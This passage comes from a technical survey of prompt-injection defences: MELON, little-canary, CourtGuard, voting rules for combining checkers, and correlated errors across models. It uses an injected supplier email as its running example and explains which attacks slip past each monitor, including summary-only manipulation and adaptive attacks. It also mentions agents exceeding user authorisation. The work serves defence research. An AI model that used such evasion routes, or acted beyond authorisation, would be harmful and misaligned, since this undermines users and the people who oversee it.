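Suppose the line in the supplier's email told the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The user asks for a summary, and the assistant fetches the email. If the attack works, the original run proposes to forward the inbox to that address. The masked run reads the same line and proposes to send mail to the same address, so MELON finds a match and blocks the call. Without that line, the masked run would normally just summarise the email, leaving no call to match.

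In the running example, the hidden line only changes the summary. Both runs may leave out the price rise and include the attacker's telephone number, but neither proposes a tool call, so MELON raises no alarm. Comparing the text of the answers wouldn't solve this, because the neutral prompt also asks for a summary, so the two answers would be similar even if the email were clean.

Several details of MELON's design reduce errors. It keeps the masked run's tool calls from earlier steps because that run has no user task to finish first and may follow the injection sooner. It also ignores differences that don't matter, such as the wording of an email to the same recipient. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses instead of only tool calls, the success rate of the strongest attack against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 17%, because the text in the two runs often differed even when the harmful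 calls were the same.

MELON raises an alarm only when a tool call in the masked run matches one in the original run. The masked prompt tells the model to carry out instructions, so the model will often follow an injection there that it ignores in the original run. An alarm on every tool call in the masked run would be simpler, but it would also stop the assistant when the attack has failed.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on the 629 AgentDojo scenarios with four attack templates. Their figures under attack are averages over the four templates, so they aren't comparable with figures from Shi and colleagues' stricter measure.

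| Working model | Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.06% | 69.08% | 80.41% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.24% | 58.78% | 68.04% |
| o3-mini | None | 15.78% | 46.50% | 57.73% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 0.95% | 36.29% | 50.52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 28.50% | 54.65% | 74.88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 1.27% | 46.30% | 63.92% |

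Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge directly whether each tool result contained an injection. With GPT-4o as the working model too, this reduced the attack success rate to 1.27%, but the assistant completed only 21% of its tasks under attack, compared with 59% for MELON. The direct check stopped the assistant whenever it found an injection, including the many that the assistant would have ignored. But it had no false positives on clean tasks, where MELON's false positive rate was 9.28%.

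That rate is nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the assistant to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms reflect real security risks. They may be right, but a user who wants help with a to-do list still doesn't get it. MELON can't easily distinguish this case from an attack because the instructions do come from the outside text. The false alarms explain only part of the drop in completed tasks, since GPT-4o completed twelve fewer with MELON than without it. Repeating the user's request in the prompt recovered eight of the twelve.

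The attacks that MELON missed confirm the weakness in the email example. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 of them, and 48 achieved their goal through the text of the answer, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In another ten, the original run used information it already had, while the masked run made a new tool call to get it, so the two runs' calls didn't match. The remaining eight involved invented information or calls to tools that didn't exist.

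The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version with many different neutral prompts. If μ is the average similarity between the original and masked runs for clean texts, θ is the alarm threshold and n is the number of prompts, the false positive rate is at most:

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

A similar bound applies to missed attacks. With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. Zhu and colleagues give 0.018%, which seems to be an arithmetic error. The bound assumes that the comparisons are independent and that attacks produce an average similarity above the threshold. An attack that only changes a summary produces no matching calls, so more prompts wouldn't help detect it. The tested version uses a single neutral prompt, which already doubles the number of model calls.

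An attacker might also exploit the difference between the two runs by writing an instruction that applies only when the user's request is present. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports successful adaptive attacks on both MELON and DataSentinel.

Later methods also look for the cause of an action. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a method that checks whether each tool call would still be justified if outside text could supply facts but couldn't steer the assistant. This should handle ordinary requests better than MELON's comparison, since an assistant often needs an address or an amount from an email to do what the user asked. But AttriGuard also examines only tool calls, not the text of the answer.

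*CausalArmor* (2026) instead removes one part of the input at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. If a piece of untrusted text has more influence than the user's request, the system activates its defence. This makes sense for an action such as a payment, which the user should have requested. It is harder to apply to a summary, because the email is supposed to determine what the summary contains. Removing the supplier's announcement of a late delivery would change the summary at least as much as removing the hidden line.

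### A small model as a decoy

A small model can also read the text first, as a decoy for the larger one. In *Read the Behavior, Not the Input*, the software studio Hermes Labs describes little-canary, an open-source tool it released in February 2026. The tool sends untrusted text to a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and searches the reply for signs of hijacking, such as adopting a new persona, repeating an injected instruction or revealing the model's own instructions. The small model is deliberately weak because attacks should hijack it more easily and with more obvious effects.

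In Hermes Labs' test on 208 attack prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 144 (69.2%) on its own. With little-canary in front, the number rose to 205 (98.6%).

It isn't clear how much the small model contributed to this. little-canary also has a filter for known attack patterns, and it can attach a warning to the working model's prompt instead of blocking suspicious text. According to Hermes Labs' *Little Canary*, the tool's package page, the filter and the small model together blocked only 37% of a different set of 160 attacks. If the same rate applied to the 208 prompts, about four fifths of the blocked prompts would have to be attacks that Opus would otherwise have followed for blocking alone to explain the improvement. That is unlikely, because a pattern filter mostly catches obvious attacks, so the warnings probably account for some of the improvement.

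The project's code page, Hermes Labs' *little-canary*, reports another test on 400 attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break each other's prompts. The full system stopped 396 with Opus as the working model and 379 with a small Llama model. The pattern filter alone blocked 241. The other 155 stopped in the Opus test include some that Opus itself refused, so this test doesn't isolate the small model's contribution either.

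The method assumes that an attack that works on the large model will also visibly affect the small one. This assumption may fail if the attack requires an ability that the small model lacks, such as decoding disguised text. The system's success rate on the set of 160 attacks was lowest for encoded or obfuscated attacks, at 40%, compared with 90% for attacks that claim a more privileged role. DataSentinel deals with this problem more directly by training the detector to follow injections instead of relying on its small size.

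The signs that little-canary looks for, such as a new persona or a leaked instruction, also suit chatbots better than the supplier's email. A small model that read the hidden line might include the attacker's number in its reply, which wouldn't match either sign. Hermes Labs found no false positives in 40 ordinary chatbot prompts, but that is too few to establish a low rate, and the test didn't cover business email. If the small model is unavailable, the tool lets all texts through.

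### One model twice, or several models

These methods differ in whether they add another model or run the same one again:

| Method | Models and runs | Reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection and DataSentinel | A detector, then the working model | The secret key is missing |
| MELON | The working model, twice at each step | Both runs propose similar tool calls |
| Counterfactual evaluation | One grading model, twice | An answer passes against a true and a false answer key |
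| little-canary | A small model, then the working model | The small model's reply shows signs of hijacking |
| Comparison across model families | Two or more models on the same task | Their answers differ too much |

Running a grading model twice can reveal an injection in a text answer. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (2025) considers students or other users who add an injection to an answer so that the model will mark it correct. The system grades the answer once with the true answer key and once with a deliberately false one. A correct answer should pass only with the true key, so an answer that passes both times is suspicious. This method relies on a change that should affect the grade in a predictable way, and no similar change has such a predictable effect on a summary of an email.

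Comparing different model families can reveal an injection without a known answer, but only if the attack affects the models differently. *Publish to Perish* (2025) gives an example of when this would work. It tested instructions hidden in scientific papers to influence reviews written by language models. One hidden text, designed for attackers who don't know which model the reviewer will use, succeeded every time with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but only 43% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

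A system that compared GPT-4o's review with Claude's would have been comparing two manipulated reviews, which might well agree. With Gemini added, it could have noticed a difference in the 57% of cases where the attack on Gemini failed. But reviews and summaries also differ when there is no injection. One model might leave the new contact person out of its summary of the supplier's email, while another includes them. Raising an alarm for every missing item would therefore produce many false positives. A telephone number that appears in only one summary would be a more useful sign.

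## How are several verdicts combined, and do more models help?

A system with several checkers needs a rule that turns their verdicts into one decision. Suppose three models read the supplier's email and only one flags it. The system could block the email because one model flagged it, or let it through because two did not.

### The rules and a worked example

Four rules are common:

- Any-flag rule: the system raises an alarm if at least one checker flags the text.
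- Majority rule: it raises an alarm if more than half of the checkers flag the text.
- Unanimous rule: it raises an alarm only if every checker flags the text.
- Weighted score: each checker gives a score, and the system raises an alarm if the weighted average passes a threshold.

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless emails. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one checker's mistake on an email doesn't make the others any more or less likely to make it. Under the any-flag rule, an attack gets through only if all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Under the majority rule, it gets through if at least two miss it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. Under the unanimous rule, it gets through if at least one misses it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

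The same reasoning gives the false positive rates. The last two columns of this table apply the rates to 100,000 emails, of which 100 contain attacks:

| Rule | Miss rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One checker alone | 20% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 |
| Any-flag | 0.8% | 14.3% | 99 | 14,248 |
| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% | 90 | 724 |
| Unanimous | 48.8% | 0.01% | 51 | 12 |

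The any-flag rule catches nearly every attack but raises more than 140 false alarms for each one it catches. With the unanimous rule, four in five alarms are real, but half the attacks get through. Only the majority rule catches a larger share of attacks than a single checker while also having a larger share of its alarms turn out to be real.

For n checkers that each flag a text with probability q, the probability that at least m of them flag it is:

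P(alarm) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. In the example, q is 0.8 for attacks and 0.05 for harmless emails.

The majority rule reduces misses only if each checker catches more than half of the attacks. If an attacker finds an attack style that each checker misses 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, while the any-flag rule misses it 22% of the time. These figures assume that the checkers' errors are independent, which is often untrue of real checkers.

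A weighted score can reproduce the other three rules. If three checkers with equal weights score each text 0 or 1, a threshold just above 0 gives the any-flag rule, 0.5 gives the majority rule, and 0.9 gives the unanimous rule. If the checkers can also give scores between 0 and 1, one high score can outweigh two that are slightly below the threshold. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.6, which is above a threshold of 0.5.

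### One flag is enough

*Palisade* (Kokkula, Aashishkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that uses the any-flag rule. The system checks each prompt in three ways before the working model receives it. A filter looks for nouns, verbs and adjectives typical of injections, a small classifier based on the language model BERT looks for patterns it learned from examples, and a larger "companion" model gives a verdict in a fixed format.

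When a prompt makes the companion follow the attacker's instructions instead of giving a verdict, ordinary code counts the prompt as an injection. Some successful attacks on the companion therefore raise an alarm, much as a missing key does in known-answer detection. This rule doesn't catch an attack that makes the companion report, in the correct format, that the prompt is clean.

Kokkula and colleagues argue that the combination is more accurate than any one layer because it misses the fewest attacks. However, the any-flag rule also keeps every layer's false alarms, so accuracy can fall even when it misses fewer attacks. They acknowledge the extra false alarms and consider them acceptable. They used a public collection of 546 prompts, apparently one that Le and colleagues criticise because its attacks repeat old templates and its harmless prompts are too simple.

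In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested the any-flag rule on far more attacks. They ran a public contest in which participants sent injected emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message without the user's permission. Afterwards, they reran four detectors on 25,323 submissions that had made the assistant use its email tool. The detectors were a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, a language model prompted to act as a judge, and two versions of TaskTracker, which looks for a change in a model's internal activations after it reads the email.

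| Detectors | Attacks missed |
|---|---:|
| Text classifier | 39.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 23.9% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 11.9% |
| These three together | 4.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.6% |
| All four together | 0.2% |

The three weaker detectors caught considerably more attacks together than separately, but they still missed about seven times as many as the judge did alone. Adding them to the judge reduced missed attacks from roughly 150 to roughly 50. None of the detectors flagged any of the harmless emails, so the extra detectors did not seem to increase false alarms. But those emails were synthetic, and real business email would be a harder test.

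Combining defences also helped during the contest, when teams could keep trying. In one scenario with GPT-4o-mini as the working model, 32% of the teams that tried to get past the judge eventually succeeded, compared with 17% for all the defences combined, which also included a method for marking untrusted text.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found a much worse trade-off with seven safeguards against jailbreaks. Their working model was Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Without safeguards, it refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. It refused between 8% and 39% with one safeguard at a time, and 83% with all seven.

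The combined safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard on its own. The other 23 points came from interactions between safeguards. One safeguard adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse, and another replaces the prompt with several altered copies and takes a vote on the results. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A developer therefore can't reliably calculate a combined system's false positive rate from separate tests of its parts.

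The additional safeguards also did little to stop attacks. A single guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, and all seven safeguards reduced it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this test. The guard model alone refused 26% of the harmless prompts, and adding the other six safeguards more than tripled that rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs that didn't include the guard model, and none stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone.

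### Every checker must agree

Claude Code's auto mode uses the unanimous rule to avoid interrupting the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that reviews actions that could do damage. The checker is first instructed to give a one-word verdict and to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning in writing before it decides. The system blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

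| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The changes are in the direction the worked example predicts. In a session with 100 harmless actions under review, the first stage alone would raise eight or nine false alarms on average, and the two stages together would raise fewer than one. Adding the second stage also roughly triples the number of misses. The 52 real cases were actions in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, so the results don't directly measure how well the system catches prompt injection.

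The second stage adds little computation because it runs only when the first stage flags an action. The any-flag rule can also save computation if the checkers run one after another and stop at the first flag. But most emails are harmless, so every checker would still have to read nearly all of them.

The system also reduces the harm from a false alarm. It tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do.

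### Majorities and averages

Larger committees can be harder to attack under the majority rule. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results, adapted from an earlier study, for committees of models that grade text which may contain an injection. An adaptive attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven.

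This improvement is too large to come from the number of votes alone. If three members are independent and equally vulnerable, each must fail about 43% of the time for their majority vote to fail 39.4% of the time. A majority vote of seven such members would still fail about 35% of the time. The models added to the larger committees were therefore probably harder to fool, or the attack was less suited to them.

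Averaging can also help small detectors. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a system that averages the probabilities from three small neural networks and compares the result with a tuned threshold. The system reached an F1 score of 0.92, higher than any of the three networks alone.

Le and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested whether weighted scores also improve stronger checkers. They used the 929 prompts described in section 1, of which 159 were attacks. The harmless prompts included real instructions that resemble attacks, such as abrupt orders to change a document's format. The attacks were direct, so the study doesn't cover instructions hidden in an email.

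Five general-purpose models served as judges. Each judge had to ignore any fictional or academic framing, classify the request, draft a verdict, look for reasons why the draft might be wrong, and then give a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Code converted this into a score. A confident verdict of "safe" scored 0, an unsure "safe" 0.4, an unsure "attack" 0.6 and a confident "attack" 1. Medium confidence gave 0.2 or 0.8. The combined score was:

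mixture score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a judge's score and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Le and colleagues searched a grid of weights and thresholds for the combination with the highest F1 score. They divided the prompts into five parts, chose the weights and threshold on four parts, and tested them on the fifth. They did this five times, testing on a different part each time, and averaged the results.

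| Number of judges | Best group | F1 | Groups tested | Groups that beat their best smaller group |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | 5 | – |
| 2 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | 0.896 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 5 | 0 |

Adding judges usually didn't help. Six of the ten pairs did worse than the better of their two judges, and every group of four did worse than the best group of three within it. The largest loss among the pairs was 0.028, from combining Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

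Even the gains were small. Each attack accounts for 0.6 percentage points of recall in this test. Over all 929 prompts, the best pair of judges made roughly five fewer mistakes than the best single judge, and the best group of three made only one or two fewer than the best pair. The best pair and the best group of three were each the best of ten results, so part of the gain may be luck.

The three judges often seem to fail on the same prompts, which limits the benefit of combining them. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.1 alone missed 34 attacks and flagged three harmless prompts, GPT-5-mini missed 27 and flagged 15, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 17 and flagged 28. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would miss about 11 attacks and flag about one harmless prompt, for an F1 score of 0.96. The measured score was 0.901, even with tuned weights.

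Le and colleagues attribute the losses in larger groups to conflicting signals, but overfitting seems at least as likely. A mixture can give an unhelpful judge very little weight, so with a fine enough grid it should never do worse than its best member on the prompts used for tuning. It can do worse on new prompts if the weights fit chance patterns in the tuning data. Each tuning set had only about 127 attacks, and every added judge gave the search more ways to fit them.

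How well a judge performed alone didn't fully predict how much it helped a group. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the five, to the best pair raised the F1 score by 0.0025, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash lowered it by 0.0079. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that a weak judge can contribute something new. That is plausible, but both differences come from only a few prompts.

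Running several models in parallel also takes as long as the slowest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 5.9 seconds per prompt and GPT-5.1 took 4.0, compared with 1.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. GovTech uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite alone to protect its live chatbots. Le and colleagues suggest using the best pair to label data offline, where speed matters less.

### Two models argue and a third decides

Checkers can also exchange arguments before one of them gives a verdict. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested a system modelled on a court. One checker writes an argument that a prompt is an injection, another writes an argument that it is harmless, and a third reads the prompt and both arguments and decides. All three use the same underlying model with different instructions.

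Wu and Maslowski compared this with a single direct judge for three small open models. The tests included 5,000 attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest, and 330 harmless prompts from a collection called NotInject, which contain words typical of injections. They also used a collection from the company Qualifire that mixes jailbreaks with harmless prompts. In this table, each cell gives the error rate of the direct judge followed by that of the court:

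| Model | Contest attacks missed | NotInject prompts flagged | Qualifire jailbreaks missed | Qualifire harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.3% → 26.2% | 41.5% → 26.4% | 1.4% → 35.3% | 58.1% → 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 40.2% → 85.1% | 9.4% → 5.5% | 40.2% → 66.5% | 13.3% → 11.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 82.6% → 74.4% | 0.9% → 0.9% | 51.9% → 67.8% | 5.4% → 3.2% |

The court raised fewer false alarms in every comparison except one, which was a tie. It also missed more attacks in every comparison except with Phi-4-mini on the contest attacks, where it missed somewhat fewer, though still about three quarters of them.

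A higher threshold would also reduce false alarms and increase misses, but the court seems to do worse than that. On the Qualifire collection, the direct judge based on Gemma flagged 99% of jailbreaks and 58% of harmless prompts, a difference of 40 percentage points. For the court, the difference was 13 points. It also fell from 46 to 22 points with Llama and from 43 to 29 with Phi. The arguments therefore made the models worse at separating jailbreaks from harmless prompts, as well as less likely to raise an alarm.

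Wu and Maslowski suggest that the direct judge often settles on a verdict at the start of its answer and may draw on patterns it learned in training. The court instead depends on how well a small model can weigh two arguments. The design may also favour the attacker, because one model is instructed to find an innocent explanation for every prompt. For the supplier's email, it could argue that the hidden telephone number belongs to the new contact person. This would give the deciding model a plausible defence of the attack without the attacker having to write one.

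A similar arrangement worked better on a different task. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether a jailbreak had produced a harmful answer. A critic and a defender argued for several rounds before a judge decided. The researchers measured how well the verdicts matched human labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 in every role, the system scored 0.73. An earlier multi-agent method with the same model scored 0.55, and GPT-4o as a single judge scored 0.76.

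Lin and colleagues' system could examine the answer that the attack had produced, whereas CourtGuard had to judge a prompt before there was an answer. Lin and colleagues' system also screened out obvious refusals, removed distracting text and gave both sides the same five criteria to argue about, which may explain part of its success.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that discussion alone improves accuracy. In its mathematical model, each participant updates its belief after reading the others' answers, but its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same between rounds. Most of the improvement in such systems comes from the majority vote at the end. CourtGuard has no vote, because only one model decides.

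### Voting on an answer and trying again

The methods so far stop when a text is rejected. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, instead have the working model write a new answer after each rejection. For each answer, n checkers vote on whether it is acceptable, and the user receives the first answer that at least k of them approve. The checkers are usually repeated runs of one model, with some randomness in its output so that the votes can differ.

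With this method, rejecting a good answer only adds time and computing, since the user still gets another answer. The system can therefore use stricter checks than one that has to refuse the request when an answer fails.

If each checker approves an answer with probability a, the answer passes with probability:

p(a) = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

This is the formula from the worked example, with approvals in place of flags. Let b be the share of answers that are bad before any checking, and let a_b and a_g be the average approval rates for bad and good answers. The share of bad answers among those that users receive is then:

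failure rate = b × p(a_b) / [b × p(a_b) + (1 − b) × p(a_g)]

In one of Watts and Sokol's two tasks, a customer service chatbot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret. They chose one attack prompt that sometimes worked and collected 50 responses to it. Eleven revealed something about the password, so b was 0.22. They then ran 50 checks on each response. The checkers approved the bad responses 18.4% of the time and the good ones 95.3% of the time.

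With these averages, the formula predicts that the failure rate will fall tenfold each time the cost rises by the equivalent of about 3.5 unchecked answers. Watts and Sokol extrapolated this to one failure in a trillion at the cost of 41 unchecked answers. A more cautious version, which uses a separate approval rate for each of the 50 responses, put the cost at 160 unchecked answers.

They then tested the system with six checkers and a stated threshold of four approvals, until it had accepted 1,000 responses. Of these, 32 were unsafe, a failure rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 4.5%). This lies between Watts and Sokol's predictions of 2.2% from the averages and 4.2% from the more cautious version.

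However, the trials probably required only three approvals, not the stated four. The formula gives the 2.2% failure rate only with three approvals, and with four it predicts 0.35%. In the other task, where a user pressed a model to change its answer to a maths problem, the system accepted 42% of the answers. The formula gives 43% for three approvals and 31% for four.

Even with three approvals, the averages underestimated how often a leak would get past the checkers. In the password trial, the chatbot produced 1,137 responses, of which 168 were unsafe. The system rejected 137 responses, 136 of them correctly, so 32 unsafe responses passed. That is 19% of the unsafe responses, compared with the 8% that the formula predicts. The overall failure rate came closer to the prediction because the chatbot leaked the password in 15% of its responses in the trial instead of 22%.

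The extrapolation from the averages assumes that every bad response has the same chance of fooling a checker. The checkers approved bad responses 101 times out of 550. That could mean that the eleven responses were about equally convincing, or that one passed all 50 checks and the other ten passed about five each. In the second case, the convincing response would make up one in 50 of the chatbot's responses. It would pass any number of checkers, so it would always make up at least 2.5% of the responses that users received.

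Watts and Sokol's more cautious version allows for such differences, but only among the 50 responses they collected. They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as cost rises if, of all possible responses, the one with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when there are so many possible responses. Fifty responses can't rule out a rare leak that the checkers nearly always approve, such as one that disguises the password. If such a leak occurred once in a million responses, the failure rate could not fall to one in a trillion. All 50 responses also came from a single attack prompt, and another prompt could produce leaks that the checkers approve more often.

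Writing a new answer also helps only if the working model sometimes produces a good one. If the hidden line in the supplier's email hijacks every summary, b is 1, and the formula gives a failure rate of 100% for any number of checkers. Stricter checks would make the system write more summaries, but the first one to pass would still contain the attacker's telephone number. A developer could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and refusing the request after the last one fails, though the user would then get no summary.

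## Do different models miss the same attacks?

In the worked example in section 4, the three checkers' errors are independent, and only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. Real detectors' errors are not fully independent. In the data from the LLMail-Inject contest, about 1.1% of attacks would have got past all three weaker detectors if their errors were independent, but 4.4% did. With the language-model judge added, the four detectors would have missed about two of the 25,323 attacks if their errors were independent, but they missed roughly 50.

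Other tests have found much more overlap between models' errors, though most of them used ordinary questions instead of injections.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Some attacks are hard for any checker to detect. If the hidden line in the supplier's email reads like a normal request from the supplier, no model has much evidence of an attack. Developers also train different models on much of the same web text and use similar methods to teach them to follow instructions. Some companies build on another company's published model, or train their own model on its answers. Checkers from two different companies may therefore have the same weakness.

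These causes are difficult to tell apart. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated jailbreak search twice against an unprotected model and recorded which harmful requests succeeded. The two runs' results had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get past the model than others. The researchers then attacked each of their seven safeguards and could not distinguish the correlation for any of the 21 pairs from that baseline. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards share a flaw or just face the same easy and hard requests.

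*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether common origins affected hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

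In the larger collection, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they were unrelated. In the smaller collection, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only two points in that collection. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

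These percentages don't carry over directly to detection. A checker usually gives one of two verdicts, so two checkers that both miss an attack have given the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for detection is how often both checkers are wrong on the same input.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap after allowing for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent (0.9² + 0.1²). Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

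similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

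Similarity also affects how one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A checker that reads the working model's answer may likewise be too lenient if the two models are closely related.

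### Nine judges, about two votes

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding judges. When a system averages several votes, independent errors partly cancel out, so the average is more stable than a single vote. Errors that occur together don't cancel. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose average would be as stable as that of the real group:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

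Here k is the number of judges, and the mean correlation is the average over all pairs of judges. The correlation is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. The number of effective votes is k when the mean correlation is 0 and falls to one when it is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives:

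9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

At this correlation, five judges already have 1.95 effective votes, and even an unlimited number would have only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two further sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

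All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. A shared bias explains many of these failures, since about half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction". Some of the other errors may reflect disputed labels, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those the annotators disagreed on most. The annotators' errors were also correlated, but less so. The formula gave the annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of items.

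The effective number of votes is useful for judging an average or a majority vote, but it doesn't give the miss rate of an any-flag system. Kohli's judges were each wrong on about 32% of items on average. If they behaved like 2.18 independent judges, they would all be wrong on nearly 9% of items, but the measured rate was 5.1%.

### The attacks that every checker misses

The co-failure rate is the share of cases on which every model in a group is wrong. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, explains why this rate limits the accuracy of any system that selects one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model. If every member is wrong, the system has no right answer to select, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate.

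Some attacks get through even when a flag from any one checker is enough to raise the alarm. The miss rate of such a system is exactly the checkers' co-failure rate on attacks, which is the share of attacks that all of them miss. Giving the checkers different weights or requiring more flags can't reduce it.

Chen measured the co-failure rate of 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, a rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Any three of these models would fail together at least as often on the same problems, because all three failed on those 17.

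Average pairwise correlation can't determine this rate. Suppose three checkers each miss 20 of 100 attacks, and every pair shares four misses. That is exactly what independent errors would produce for a pair (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so all the correlations are zero. But the misses could still be distributed in either of these ways:

| Attacks missed by | First case | Second case |
|---|---:|---:|
| No checker | 52 | 48 |
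| Exactly one | 36 | 48 |
| Exactly two | 12 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |

An any-flag system would catch every attack in the first case and miss 4% in the second. With three fully independent checkers, it would miss 0.8%. The miss rates and pairwise correlations alone aren't enough to tell which of these three cases applies.

Estimates from pairwise correlations tend to understate how often large groups of models fail together. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between the 67 models, and it predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%, while the measured rate was 5.2%. The predictions were accurate for pairs, but the error grew with group size.

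Chen's explanation is that a few questions defeat every model, whatever the models do on the rest. Let s be the share of such questions, and suppose that on the others each of m models fails independently with probability a. The co-failure rate is then:

co-failure rate = s + (1 − s) × aᵐ

The second term soon becomes tiny as the group grows, but s stays the same.

Now suppose that the three checkers from section 4 have a co-failure rate of 10%. Each still misses 20% of attacks overall. The formula fits these figures if about 9.9% of attacks fool all three and each checker independently misses 11.2% of the rest. If their false alarms remain independent, the results are:

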